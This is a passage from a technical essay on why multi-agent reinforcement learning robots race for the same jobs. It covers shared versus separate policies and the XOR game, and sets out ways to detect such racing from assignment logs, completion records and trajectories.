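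The problem also grows with the team. If *n* identical robots choose at random among *n* equal jobs, a share $(1-1/n)^n$ of the jobs goes unserved on average. This share is 25% for two robots, 33% for five, and nearly 37% for very large teams. The chance that five robots all choose different jobs is about 4%.

Researchers usually study the simplest version, the XOR game, in which two agents receive 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that a shared policy cannot solve it. If each agent picks the first action with probability α, the expected reward is 2α(1 − α), which is at most one half however long the agents train.

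Agents with identical policies collide more often when the randomness is removed from their choices. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested several common algorithms on the XOR game. The agents succeeded half the time when they sampled actions from their policies, and never when they took the most probable action. Designers often switch to the most probable action after training because it makes a robot more predictable. In the two-zone game, robots that had chosen A five times in seven would then always choose A, so they would collide on every trip and earn 10.

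### Why retraining one robot does not help

Training one of the two robots further while the other stays as it is will not fix this once no small change to their shared policy improves the result. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in games where all players receive the same payoff, no change by a single player can then improve the result either, however large. In other words, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

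The two-zone game shows why. If one robot goes to A with probability 5/7, the other expects

$$\tfrac57\cdot 10+\tfrac27\cdot 14=\tfrac{78}{7}\ \text{ at A,}\qquad \tfrac57\cdot 14+\tfrac27\cdot 4=\tfrac{78}{7}\ \text{ at B}$$

Both zones are worth exactly the same to it, so its reward contains nothing to learn from.

The balance is unstable once both robots can change their policies. If the first robot drifts to choosing A 80% of the time, the other expects 10.8 at A and 12 at B. It shifts towards B, which makes A better for the first robot, and eventually they always choose different targets. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside some special cases, a team whose best identical policy involves randomness can do better by letting the agents' policies differ. In randomly generated games with two to five players, the best identical policy they found involved randomness in 36% to 60% of cases,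 depending on the size of the game.

### Starting positions as a tie-breaker

Real robots are never in exactly the same place, and a shared policy can use the difference. A single network could learn the rule "go to the near shelf if you are the closer robot, and otherwise go to the other one" and apply it to both robots in the opening example, which start ten and twelve cells from the near shelf. But each robot would have to observe both its own distance and its teammate's, and it can't compare them with RWARE's default view of 3×3 cells or the four numbers in the coin world. Limited observation is therefore more harmful when agents share a policy, because it can hide the differences that would have let them split up.

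Patil and colleagues found that ordinary differences in position can be enough to send agents to different targets. They compared their method, which gives agents a random ranking (described below), with a version that had no ranking. The two did about equally well in a foraging task where food reappeared at random places. The random placement kept putting the agents in different situations, so the ranking added little.

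Agents can see each other and still go for the same target. *Featured Use Cases*, a documentation page for the multi-agent simulation library Abmarl, describes foragers that share one policy and observe everything within three squares, including each other. While they could see no resources, they spread out over the map and moved apart whenever two came close. But once a resource came into view, they went straight for it, and several often went for the same one.

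Agents that share a network can still learn to compete if the algorithm credits each agent's moves with that agent's own reward, just as separate learners do in the two-zone game with private rewards. The developers say that these foragers have no incentive to compete because they all train the same policy, but they also say that each forager earns a reward for the resources it collects itself. Some of the convergence among the foragers may therefore have been competitive, and the videos alone don't show whether it was.

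### Labels and separate networks

A designer can also make the agents different from each other. The simplest way is to keep one shared network and label the agents, as Papoudakis and colleagues did. Fu and colleagues tested this on a game called Bridge, which resembles Altmann and colleagues' doorway except that the agents train together. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must wait. The best possible score is −0.48. A shared network without labels scored −0.64, while a shared network with labels and a pair of separate networks both reached −0.48 in all three training runs.

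Labels are less reliable in larger teams. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used a repeated game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. The best possible score is 1, and the table gives average scores over ten training runs.

| Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
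| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

In principle, a shared network with labels can represent any set of separate policies. Tessera and colleagues trace its poor results to conflicts during training. When two agents with similar observations need different actions, an update to the shared weights that helps one agent hurts the other. When the researchers gave the network only the label as input, scores rose and the conflict almost disappeared. This supports their explanation, though it isn't a usable fix for a robot that has to navigate.

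Their alternative is a second network that takes an agent's label and outputs the weights of that agent's policy. The agents still share what they learn, through the second network, but each has its own policy. On Dispersion, a simulated task in which four agents need complementary roles, this method did as well as fully separate networks, while ordinary shared networks with labels did poorly.

Separate networks also have drawbacks. Each learns only from its own agent's experience, unless the designer pools the data as Christianos and colleagues did. When Tessera and colleagues reversed their game and rewarded sixteen agents for choosing the same action, a shared network scored 1.00 and separate networks scored 0.07. In one of Fu and colleagues' simulated battles, a shared network won 92% of the time and separate networks won 13%. Warehouse robots need to learn both common and individual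 behavior, since they should drive in much the same way without all going to the same shelf.

Identical policies can also send agents to no target at all. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) describes a task with two agents and two goals. In one version, the team's reward depended on whichever goal was served worse. The best identical policy steered both agents to the midpoint between the goals. Agents with separate policies moved apart and took one goal each.

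### Memory and chance

Memory can turn one chance split into a lasting division of labour. Suppose the two-zone game repeats, with new jobs in both zones each round. Each robot chooses A with probability 5/7 until the two happen to split, and from then on each returns to the zone it served last. The chance of a split in any round is 41%, so the first one takes about two and a half rounds on average. After that, the robots together earn 14 every round. Without memory, they would average 11.14.

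Each robot has to remember its own choice, though, and notice whether another robot made the same one. In Tessera and colleagues' game, the agents observed the whole team's previous actions, but the shared network without labels still scored only 0.50 with two agents. Presumably an agent can't make much use of those observations if it can't tell which action was its own.

For memory to help robots choose different targets, the robots must also differ in some way at the start. Patil and colleagues cite Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot break a tie with any deterministic procedure. If two identical robots with deterministic policies start in the same situation, they choose the same action, get the same observation and store the same memory, so they choose the same action again.

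Their solution is to let the agents draw lots. At every step, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it. Each agent then takes account of teammates with higher numbers, so the agent with the highest number ignores the others. With this small amount of communication, the agents solved the XOR game every time. With random noise inside the network instead, they had no common ranking and solved it only half the time. However, training with lots did not converge with five agents and five actions.

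### Hawks and doves

Agents with separate networks can settle into different roles without labels or any plan by the designer. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a 64×64 grid from symmetric starting positions. In one version they faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. Each agent observed both positions and received a private reward for reaching the far side, with a small penalty for every step and a large one for a collision.

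One agent learned to drive straight across, while the other learned to step aside when they faced each other and to wait when their paths crossed. Their roles depended on which agent happened to reach its goal first early in training. That agent then refined the direct route, and its teammate learned to give way.

The names come from a classic model of animal conflict in which "hawks" fight and "doves" give way. Write $r_s$ for the reward for going straight while the other agent avoids, $r_a$ for avoiding and $r_d$ for a collision. Then

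$$r_s>r_a>r_d$$

An agent does better by giving way when it faces a hawk, since $r_a$ is greater than $r_d$, and by going straight when it faces a dove. So once the roles are in place, neither agent gains by changing its own move, although the hawk always earns more.

The two-zone game with private rewards has a similar structure when B is worth 6, so which robot gets A could depend on chance events early in training.

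Reddi and Vinnicombe show that such roles can form, but not how often, because they report no success rates and don't say how many training runs ended this way. Their agents also had different goals and only needed to avoid each other. The roles are also specific to the pair of agents that trained together. Two hawks from different training runs would probably collide if paired, because neither has learned to give way. A warehouse could therefore lose a division of labour if it replaces one robot's policy or mixes robots from two suppliers.

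### Overlaps that remain

Agents can race each other even when they share a reward, have separate networks and see everyone's position. Kamthan (2025), in *Learning to Lead Themselves*, trained three simulated agents to cover three landmarks, as a simplified model of drones dividing up deliveries. The shared reward was Li and colleagues' MiniDist with each distance squared. The agents observed every landmark and each other's positions and velocities, but sent no messages. An episode succeeded if each landmark had a different agent within 0.10 units, on a map 2 units wide.

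The agents succeeded in 91% of episodes, with a spread of 3.5 percentage points over five training runs. In the other 9%, either two agents went for the same landmark or an agent moved back and forth without settling on one. Kamthan attributes many of these failures to the starting positions and to indecision near landmarks at the edge of the map. The training method rewarded the agents for keeping some randomness in their actions, which may have made it harder for them to commit to a landmark.

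The 9% figure may be unreliable. It comes from runs of 100 training episodes, but Kamthan says that in a longer run the agents acted almost at random for the first 200 episodes and rarely covered all the landmarks. These results seem inconsistent if the set-up was the same. The failures also aren't broken down by type, so two agents may have gone for the same landmark in well under 9% of episodes.

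## Finding racing in assignment and completion-location records

The simplest record of a robot team's work lists which robot finished each job, where and when. This completion-location data can show how the robots divided the work. But it leaves out every trip that ended without a delivery, so it doesn't show the trips wasted by racing.

### What to log

Suppose the first robot in the opening example delivers the near shelf at step 25 and the second delivers the far shelf at step 55. A full log of their choices looks like this:

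| Robot | Job | Zone | Chosen at step | Outcome | Other jobs open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near shelf | Aisle 1 | 0 | Delivered at step 25 | Far shelf |
| 2 | Near shelf | Aisle 1 | 0 | Gave up at step 12 | Far shelf |
| 2 | Far shelf | Aisle 2 | 12 | Delivered at step 55 | None |

A completion record keeps only the first and third rows, which show one robot finishing a job in aisle 1 and the other finishing a job in aisle 2. From these rows, the robots appear to have divided the work perfectly. The evidence of the race is in the second row, so the log needs to include every job a robot sets out for, including those it never finishes.

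With such a log, an operator can apply the definition of racing by checking whether two robots headed for the same job while some other open job had no robot heading for it. The list of open jobs matters because two robots that head for the only open job are not racing.

Robots don't always make an explicit choice that software can log. An RWARE policy outputs turns and forward moves rather than a destination, so an analyst has to infer the destination from the robot's path. The log also needs to include each robot's reward to show whether a race was competitive or redundant.

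### Does each agent keep to its own zone?

With completion records alone, one can still check whether each robot tends to work in its own part of the floor. Count the jobs that each robot finished in each zone, and divide by the total number of jobs to get a share $p(a,z)$ for agent *a* and zone *z*. The mutual information between agent and zone is

$$I(A;Z)=\sum_{a,z}p(a,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,z)}{p(a)\,p(z)}$$

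where $p(a)$ is the agent's share of all jobs and $p(z)$ is the zone's share. It measures, in bits, how much the name of the robot reveals about where the job was.

Suppose two robots finish the same number of jobs. The first does 90% of its jobs in zone A and 10% in zone B, and the second does the reverse. The table gives the shares.

| | Zone A | Zone B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 45% | 5% |
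| **Robot 2** | 5% | 45% |

Each robot and each zone accounts for half of the jobs, so every product $p(a)\,p(z)$ is 0.25, and

$$I=0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25}+0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information here is at most 1 bit, which the robots would reach if each worked only in its own zone. If both robots split their jobs evenly between the zones, each cell holds 25% of the jobs and the mutual information is 0.

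A value of 0 does not prove racing. The robots may swap zones every hour, so that over a whole day each does half its work in each zone, although they are never in the same zone together. A separate table for each hour would show this. Or each robot may take the nearest job after every delivery, which is often sensible and can carry it all over the floor.

High mutual information does not rule out racing either. Suppose both robots always head for zone A first, but one is slightly faster and always wins. The other then goes to zone B and does the job there. They race in every round, but the completion record shows the faster robot only in A and the slower one only in B, which gives a full bit of mutual information.

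Short records also exaggerate the figure, because chance alone gives each robot a few extra jobs in some zone. If *r* robots finish *N* jobs in *c* zones and the zones have nothing to do with the robots, the estimate still averages about

$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits. That is only 0.04 for two robots, two zones and 20 jobs, but 0.30 for six robots, six zones and 60 jobs. A practical check is to shuffle the robots' names in the record many times and see how often the shuffled value is as high as the real one.

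### Vehicles with favourite tasks

In the automated guided vehicle study whose rewards were compared earlier, Li and colleagues also counted how often each vehicle reached each task under their potential-field reward. With three vehicles, each with its own MADDPG network, vehicle 1 chose task 1 in 97% of episodes. With BiCNet's shared parameters, vehicle 1 reached each of the three tasks about 30% of the time.

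If the other two MADDPG vehicles concentrated on tasks of their own as strongly as the first did, the mutual information between vehicle and task would be about 1.36 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. For BiCNet it would be close to zero, but the BiCNet vehicles served slightly more of the tasks.

The difference was larger with six vehicles. Under MADDPG, vehicles 2 and 6 always went to task 3, and no vehicle reached task 1. If the other four each had a task to themselves, the mutual information would be 2.25 bits out of a possible 2.58, which looks like strong specialisation. But a team that never serves one of the six tasks can serve at most 83.3% of them. The team served 80.22%, so this clash could account for most of the failures. The BiCNet vehicles had no such clash and served more tasks.

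Li and colleagues suggest that each MADDPG network came to prefer whichever task rewarded it early in training. The BiCNet vehicles usually went to the nearest task instead. Two vehicles with fixed preferences can settle permanently on the same task, and a mutual-information score barely reflects this because both vehicles are perfectly predictable. Counting how often each task went unserved would have revealed the problem immediately.

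The simulator put the tasks at new random positions in every episode, so vehicle 1's preference for task 1 was for its number on the list, not its location. A table of vehicles against floor zones would probably have shown no preference. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to count by job number, job type or location, and that choice can completely change the result.

The counts also don't establish the cause. The reward suggests that vehicles 2 and 6 were redundant rather than competing, because under its shared distance term, as the paper describes it, either vehicle would have earned more by moving to task 1.

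### Counting conflicts when agents choose

Finding the wasted choices themselves requires a record of what agents chose before anyone knew who would get the job. Cardei and colleagues built a simulator for this purpose, the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT). All the agents start at the same point on a grid of scattered tasks. Each agent can observe the whole state, including how far away the tasks are and which are still open. A free agent picks an open task, travels to it, works there for a fixed number of steps and then picks again. It can't switch tasks on the way. Agents can pass through each other, so traffic jams don't complicate the record.

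If several agents pick the same task at the same step, the nearest one keeps it. The others idle for that step and then choose again. The simulator removes the task from the list once an agent has it, so no other agent can choose it later.

Let $n_t(j)$ be the number of agents that pick task *j* at decision point *t*. The number of assignment conflicts is

$$K_t=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\,[\,n_t(j)>1\,]$$

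where the bracketed term counts 1 if more than one agent picked the task and 0 otherwise. Forced idling, $F_t$, is the number of agents that lose their choice. Assignment diversity, $D_t$, is the number of different tasks that agents keep after the simulator has settled the conflicts. The table gives the three measures for four agents choosing among tasks called W, X, Y and Z.

| Choices | Conflicts | Forced idling | Diversity |
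|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| W, W, X, Y | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W, W, X, X | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| W, W, W, X | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| W, W, W, W | 1 | 3 | 1 |

$K_t$ counts contested tasks regardless of how many agents contest each one, so the second and last rows have the same $K_t$ but differ in forced idling. Cardei and colleagues divide both measures by the number of decision points to compare episodes of different lengths. They also measure throughput, the number of tasks completed per step, because a team can avoid conflicts while completing few tasks.

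Diversity adds little information about the division of labour beyond what $F_t$ and throughput already provide. Every agent that chooses a task either keeps it or loses it, so $D_t$ is the number of choosing agents minus $F_t$. The published averages for diversity per agent are also almost the same as throughput divided by the number of agents. For MAPPO with three agents and 12 tasks, for example, the two figures are 0.137 and 0.136. This is expected, because every task an agent keeps becomes one completed task.

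Some conflicts in STAT are not races as defined at the start. A free agent must pick a task while any is open. If two agents become free when one task is left, both must pick it, and the simulator records a conflict although neither had an alternative. In the smallest settings, with only six tasks, one such conflict at the end of an episode could noticeably raise the average. STAT also misses races that start late, such as when a robot in a warehouse without a shared list of claims sets off for a shelf that another robot has been approaching for ten steps.

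### Similar returns, different conflicts

Cardei and colleagues used these measures to test whether teams with similar returns also coordinate in similar ways. They trained nine algorithms on nine STAT settings, with three to nine agents and 6 to 100 tasks, and repeated each training run with five random seeds. One algorithm was too computationally demanding to run beyond the three smallest settings. They could therefore compare 36 pairs of algorithms in each of those three settings and 28 in each of the other six, for a total of 276 comparisons.

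In 121 of these pairs, the two algorithms' average returns were within 1% of each other. Of those, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts, and the same 31 plus 7 others differed at least twofold in forced idling. The table also gives results for looser definitions of a similar return.

| Returns within | Pairs | Twofold gap in conflicts | Twofold gap in forced idling | Fivefold gap in either |
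|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 121 | 31 | 38 | 9 |
| 2% | 199 | 58 | 80 | 20 |
| 3% | 244 | 76 | 103 | 27 |

The largest setting, with five agents and 100 tasks, has an extreme example of two methods with similar returns but very different conflict rates. Independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns the value of its own actions separately, had an average return of 6,106, and MAA2C, which trains with central information, had 6,090. But IQL's agents had about six times as many conflicts per decision point (0.101 against 0.016) and about nine times as much forced idling (0.154 against 0.017).

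These ratios make the waste look bigger than it was. The IQL team finished about 0.203 tasks per step, so 100 tasks took roughly 490 steps, or 2,460 steps of agent time. Agents keep at least one task at every decision point, so there were at most 100 decision points and about 15 lost turns. The ninefold difference therefore involves less than 1% of the team's time. IQL even had slightly higher throughput than MAA2C.

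The rules of STAT keep conflicts cheap. Each agent pays 1 point for every step on which it doesn't complete a task, and earns

$$\left(30-0.5\left\lfloor\tfrac{t}{10}\right\rfloor\right)\left(1+0.1\,C_t\right)$$

for completing one at step *t*, where $C_t$ is the team's total number of completed tasks by then. A task finished at step 20 that brings the total to three earns 29 × 1.3 = 37.7. Losing a choice costs one step of one agent's time. Even if that makes the whole episode a step longer, a team of five loses 5 points plus a little for later completions, and in one of the five-agent settings the returns are around 500. In the opening example, the second robot lost twelve moves before it learned that the shelf was gone. A twofold difference in conflicts could matter a lot more in a warehouse like that.

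The pairs are also not independent of each other. Each algorithm appears in up to eight pairs per setting, so one algorithm with many conflicts can produce several of the large gaps. The printed results for MAPPO and its independent counterpart IPPO are identical in seven of the nine settings, so seven of the 121 similar pairs compare one set of numbers with itself. Leaving those out would raise the share with a twofold gap in idling from 31% to 33%. The basic finding still holds, since the conflict rates of IQL and MAA2C in the largest setting differ by far more than their margins of error.

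All the agents in STAT train for the team's total reward, so these conflicts are redundant. A conflict count couldn't have established this without the reward. In *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates agents that spend energy on jobs and can run out of it, agents averaged 12.8 job collisions per run in a competitive setting and 8.6 in a cooperative one. Competition may have added collisions, but the cooperative setting still had about two-thirds as many.

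### More agents and more jobs

Adding agents to a fixed set of jobs increases conflicts. Cardei and colleagues increased the number of agents from three to five with 12 tasks on the same grid, and from five to nine with 25 tasks on a larger one. Forced idling per decision point rose significantly for all eight algorithms in both comparisons. For IQL, it rose from 0.27 to 0.53 in the first and from 0.33 to 0.62 in the second.

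Much of this would happen by chance. If three agents choose at random among 12 tasks, an average of 0.24 agents lose their chosen task to another agent. With five agents the average is 0.77, because ten pairs of agents could clash instead of three. A larger team may therefore have more conflicts without having learned to coordinate any worse. A fair test would compare each team with random choice for the same numbers of free agents and open tasks, which is another use for a record of the open tasks.

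Going from three agents to five enlarged the team by 67% but raised throughput by only 37% for both MAPPO and IQL. Conflicts cannot fully explain the gap, because each agent in the larger team also has fewer tasks and may have to travel farther for them.

MAPPO's return fell slightly in the same comparison, from 513 to 507, even though the team finished sooner. Each agent loses 1 point per step, and five agents used about 108 steps in total, compared with 88 for three. The lower return mostly reflects these extra step penalties, but someone who watched only the return might conclude that agents in the larger team had begun interfering with each other.

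As the number of tasks rose from 25 to 50 and then to 100, MAA2C's conflicts per decision point fell from 0.074 to 0.032 and then to 0.016. Cardei and colleagues note that total conflicts can still rise, because more tasks mean more decisions. Doubling the length and width of the grid cut MAA2C's return by a third, from 1,303 to 872, but its conflict rate also fell. Longer trips caused the loss, so a drop in return is a poor sign of racing.

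### Low interference in a team that does nothing

A team can also have few conflicts because its robots do little work and so seldom block each other. Cardei and colleagues measured the rate of cancelled movements in RWARE, which is the share of attempts to drive forward that failed because something was in the way. In a small warehouse with four robots, the rate was 0.16% for MAPPO and 2.27% for IPPO. But the MAPPO robots made an average of only 0.12 deliveries in 500 steps, while the IPPO robots made 2.71.

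The number of deliveries varied widely between training runs, with 95% intervals of ±0.31 for MAPPO and ±1.89 for IPPO, so it is too uncertain to establish how much better IPPO is in this warehouse. Cancelled movements measure traffic rather than racing, since two robots can race for a shelf along different aisles without blocking each other.

In level-based foraging, agents may be right to converge on a heavy item, because lifting it can take more than one of them. A conflict count like the one in STAT would treat successful joint lifts as mistakes, so Cardei and colleagues counted failed lifts instead. With two agents and full information, MAPPO and IQL had almost the same return, 0.984 and 0.994, but MAPPO's agents failed in 53% of their attempts and IQL's in 19%. Some attempts failed because only one of the two agents beside an item tried to lift it.

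### Unequal workloads

Racing can also make the number of jobs each robot finishes unequal. In the coin-collecting chase described earlier, one agent collected all five coins and the agent behind it collected none. A Lorenz curve shows this inequality by ranking the robots from fewest to most completed jobs and plotting their cumulative share of all jobs. If four robots complete 1, 2, 3 and 14 jobs, the curve passes through 5%, 15%, 30% and 100%. If they all complete the same number, it is a straight line.

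The Gini coefficient turns the curve into one number. For completions $x_1\le\dots\le x_n$,

$$G=\frac{2\sum_i i\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i}-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

which is 0 for equal work and 0.5 in the example. If one of the four robots did everything, it would be 0.75.

Robots can share work equally and still race constantly. In the two-zone game, two robots that always race for zone A each win half the time in the long run, so the Lorenz curve is straight even though the job in zone B goes undone. Unequal work is also ambiguous, since a robot may do less because it loses races, has longer trips, or has nothing useful to do.

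*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025) describes a task in which unequal work helped the team. Simulated robots carried pellets home through a narrow tunnel. Each robot had its own network and earned points for picking up and delivering pellets. In most versions, the robots shared these points equally. Even so, four of them often got stuck in the tunnel.

Two changes got the robots moving. The first was a virtual map on which robots left fading traces of where they had been, which nearby robots could read. With the map, three or four robots learned to keep their distance and give way, but five could still jam. The second was to train two robots together and then add the others one at a time, each learning while the earlier robots' policies stayed fixed. In the resulting team of five, two robots stayed out of the tunnel while the others worked.

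The Lorenz curves followed the same pattern. Teams of three robots divided the work equally with either training method, but teams of four and five divided it unequally, more so when they had trained in sequence. The table lists successful trips per episode for the full method and two of the standard algorithms.

| Robots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Q-networks | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 43 | 32 | 35 |
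| MAPPO | 43 | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Traces and sequential training | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 105 | 109 | 110 |

With the full method, eight robots made no more trips than four. The tunnel seems to have been full by then, so a robot that stayed at home did not reduce the team's trips. The idle robots avoided jams, but they were not dividing the labour in the sense used here, because they served no jobs.

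The order of training may have created both the inequality and the smooth traffic, because a robot that joined late had to learn around partners already using the tunnel. The study therefore doesn't show that inequality itself produced the good results. Idleness alone isn't enough to produce them either. Aina and Ha report that algorithms that train on joint actions, including MAPPO, often had two robots working while the rest waited. As teams grew, this created a bottleneck at the home area, and MAPPO's total fell to 21 trips with five robots.

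How software scores a team with no completions can also distort a measure of inequality. In RWARE, Cardei and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the robots' deliveries divided by their mean. They set it to zero when no robot delivered anything, so a team that did no work counts as perfectly equal. This probably helps to explain why the MAPPO robots, with 0.12 deliveries per episode, scored 0.15, seemingly fairer than the IPPO robots' 0.28. For foraging, they used a balance score that runs from 0 for one-sided work to 1 for equal work. They set that to zero for an idle team too, so in foraging a team that did no work counts as completely unequal.

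### Ten thousand agents with jobs of their own

Unequal completions can arise even when agents can't race for jobs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, Choe (2026) simulated 10,000 agents moving around large maps. Each agent had its own list of destinations, fixed in advance, which no other agent could take. The reward was the number of destinations the whole team reached. Testing three trained policies on eight cases of 2,500 steps each produced 240,000 individual records per map.

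Some agents get longer journeys than others by luck, so Choe calculated the ideal number of destinations for each agent, meaning how many it would have reached by the shortest paths on an empty map. Comparing the spread in actual completions with the spread in these ideal numbers separates the effects of unlucky destination lists from those of traffic. The table gives both spreads as coefficients of variation for three of the six maps, along with the average share of the ideal number that agents completed.

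| Map | Mean completed | Actual spread | Spread without traffic | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 13.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 94% |
| Berlin streets | 8.2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 62% |
| Paris streets | 8.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 65% |

In the warehouse, the busiest agent reached 29 destinations and the least busy reached 6. The spread would have been the same without traffic, so the lists of destinations explain nearly all of it. On the Berlin and Paris maps, the spread was more than twice what it would have been without traffic. In Berlin, 0.63% of agents reached no destination. Most of these kept moving, and half of them never stopped for more than 32 steps in a row, so a check for stationary robots would have missed them.

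Choe also mapped the delays by destination. They were concentrated in certain regions, including known points of congestion, and Choe suggests that congestion caused the inequality. The map supports this, but no experiment removed the congestion to confirm it. Competition for jobs can't be the cause, because the lists were fixed.

The same comparison would be useful for robots that share a pool of jobs, but it needs a different baseline because each robot's jobs depend on what the others take, which leaves no fixed list to time. An operator could instead replay the jobs in a simulator, using a simple rule that never sends two robots to one job, and measure how unequally the work is divided.

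### Reading competition from a map of completions

A plot of where each job was completed, with a colour for each robot, has the same weaknesses as the agent-by-zone table. The colours mix when robots compete, but also when they take turns or serve the nearest job.

The plot can also mislead if jobs are unevenly spread. Suppose 80% of all jobs appear in zone A. Two robots that share the work sensibly may each finish 80% of their jobs there, so the plot will show both colours crowded into A and the other zones will look neglected. Dividing the completions in each zone by the number of jobs that appeared there corrects for this. If the robots served 95% of the jobs in A and 40% of those in B, they may have been crowding into A, or B might simply be farther away.

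Kamthan's simulation of drone deliveries, in which three agents have to cover three landmarks, illustrates the limits of using position records to study competition. One heat map combines all the positions agents visited over 100 episodes, rather than the places where they completed jobs. The agents often visited the centre and the areas between landmarks, which Kamthan takes as a sign of partial specialisation. But the map pools the three agents, so it can't show whether different agents used different areas. It would look the same if they had swapped places at random throughout.

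Kamthan also reports an average distance of 0.651 between agents and interprets it as deliberate spreading. Two points placed at random on the 2-by-2 map are about 1.04 apart on average, so the agents were closer together than random placement would put them. The interpretation could still be right if the landmarks were close together, so the distance between agents needs to be compared with the distances between landmarks.

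The strongest evidence comes from the logs of the failed episodes, which show the overlaps and the indecision mentioned earlier. Kamthan describes the overlaps as two agents "competing over the same landmark". A simple score, such as the share of landmarks covered, could not have distinguished the two failures, because both can leave two of three covered.

The logs are enough to establish that agents overlapped in some episodes, but not that they competed. Under the shared reward, a second agent at a landmark added nothing to any agent's return, including its own, and would have earned more by moving to the free landmark.

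## Finding racing in trajectories and confirming its cause by experiment

Movement data show trips that completion records leave out, such as the second robot's detour to the near shelf in the opening example. They also reveal races that start late, which a count of assignment conflicts would miss. But a robot's track contains only positions, so an analyst first has to work out where each robot was going.

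### Inferring the target

A robot that is heading for a job gets steadily closer to it. Let $d_i(j,t)$ be the driving distance from robot *i* to job *j* at step *t*, measured along the aisles. The robot's approach score over the last *w* steps is

$$q_i(j,t)=\frac{d_i(j,t-w)-d_i(j,t)}{w}$$

If robots move one cell per step, a score of 1 means the robot drove straight towards the job, and −1 means it drove directly away from it. In RWARE, turning takes a step, so a robot that turns once in four steps scores 0.75 at best. With a threshold of 0.6, this would still count as an approach.

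Two jobs in the same direction can both pass the threshold. The robot's turn at the next junction usually shows which one it is heading for. Remaining distance also helps, since a robot two cells from one shelf and twenty from another is more likely to be heading for the nearer one. If neither is enough, the analyst can check where the robot eventually stopped or turned back, or leave the interval out.

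The analyst then flags every interval in which two robots approach the same open job while another open job has no robot approaching it. For each interval, they record the gap between the two arrivals, whether a robot abandoned its approach, and the wasted distance. Wasted distance is how far the losing robot drove to reach its next job, minus how far away that job was when the interval began.

In this invented trace, two robots move one cell per step on an open floor, and jobs X and Y are both open at step 0. The table gives each robot's distance to each job, with a dash once the job is gone or the robot is busy.

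| Step | Robot 1 to X | Robot 1 to Y | Robot 2 to X | Robot 2 to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| 8 | – | – | – | 8 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 0 |

By step 3, both robots have an approach score of 1 for X and −1 for Y. The flagged interval runs from step 0 to step 5, when robot 1 reaches X. Robot 2 is still four cells away, so it would have arrived four steps later. It turns round and reaches Y at step 16. It has driven 16 cells to a job that was 6 cells away at the start, so it wasted 10.

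The trace also hints at the cause. Robot 2 started well behind robot 1 and was closer to Y than to X. It probably didn't know where robot 1 was going, because if it had, it would have had no private reason to head for X. When two robots arrive almost together, the gap gives no such hint.

### How much convergence to expect by chance

Robots that ignore each other still sometimes go to the same place. Suppose two robots each spend 60% of their time in zone A and 40% in zone B. If they move independently, they are in the same zone 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A much lower figure would suggest that they avoid each other.

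Biologists who track wild animals have the same problem. *Parsimonious test of dynamic interaction* explains that they distinguish static interaction, where two animals use overlapping areas, from dynamic interaction, where one animal's movements depend on the other's. To detect dynamic interaction, they scramble the timing of the tracks and see how often the animals would still have met. One method shuffles the days within each track. Another shifts the whole track by some number of days and wraps the end around to the start.

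In *A wrap-around movement path randomization method to distinguish social and spatial drivers*, Gahm, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared shuffling and shifting on 30 simulated animals over 50 days. In runs where the animals were attracted to their nearest neighbour, both methods detected the attraction. When the animals were indifferent to each other but their home areas drifted steadily in one direction, both methods wrongly found social effects, shuffling more often than shifting. Small shifts avoided this error but caused false alarms when home areas wandered locally. A warehouse where demand moves across the floor during the day could produce similar errors, so an analyst should try several sizes of shift.

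Some pairs may also keep their original timing by chance. *Rhythm of relationships in a social fish* shifted each fish's track by zero to six whole days, so one pair in seven received the same shift and stayed synchronised.

Time shifts work as a baseline for the time robots spend in each zone, but not for their approaches to particular jobs, because a shifted robot would be driving towards shelves that nobody had requested yet. In a simulator, a better baseline comes from running the same episode twice, each time with only one of the two robots, and overlaying the two tracks up to the first pickup. The overlay shows how many shared approaches would occur if neither robot took account of the other.

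Comparing a team with this baseline shows only whether the robots respond to each other, so a team can match it and still race constantly. In the two-zone game with private rewards, each robot goes to A whether or not it has a rival, so robots tested separately would converge on A just as often.

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) measured how often two predators in a simulated hunt split up, meaning that they had different nearest prey. It compared trained predators with random ones facing the same trained prey, so that the prey's skill would not be mistaken for the predators' coordination. A difference counted only if it went the same way in at least eight of ten training runs, passed a significance test and reached five percentage points.

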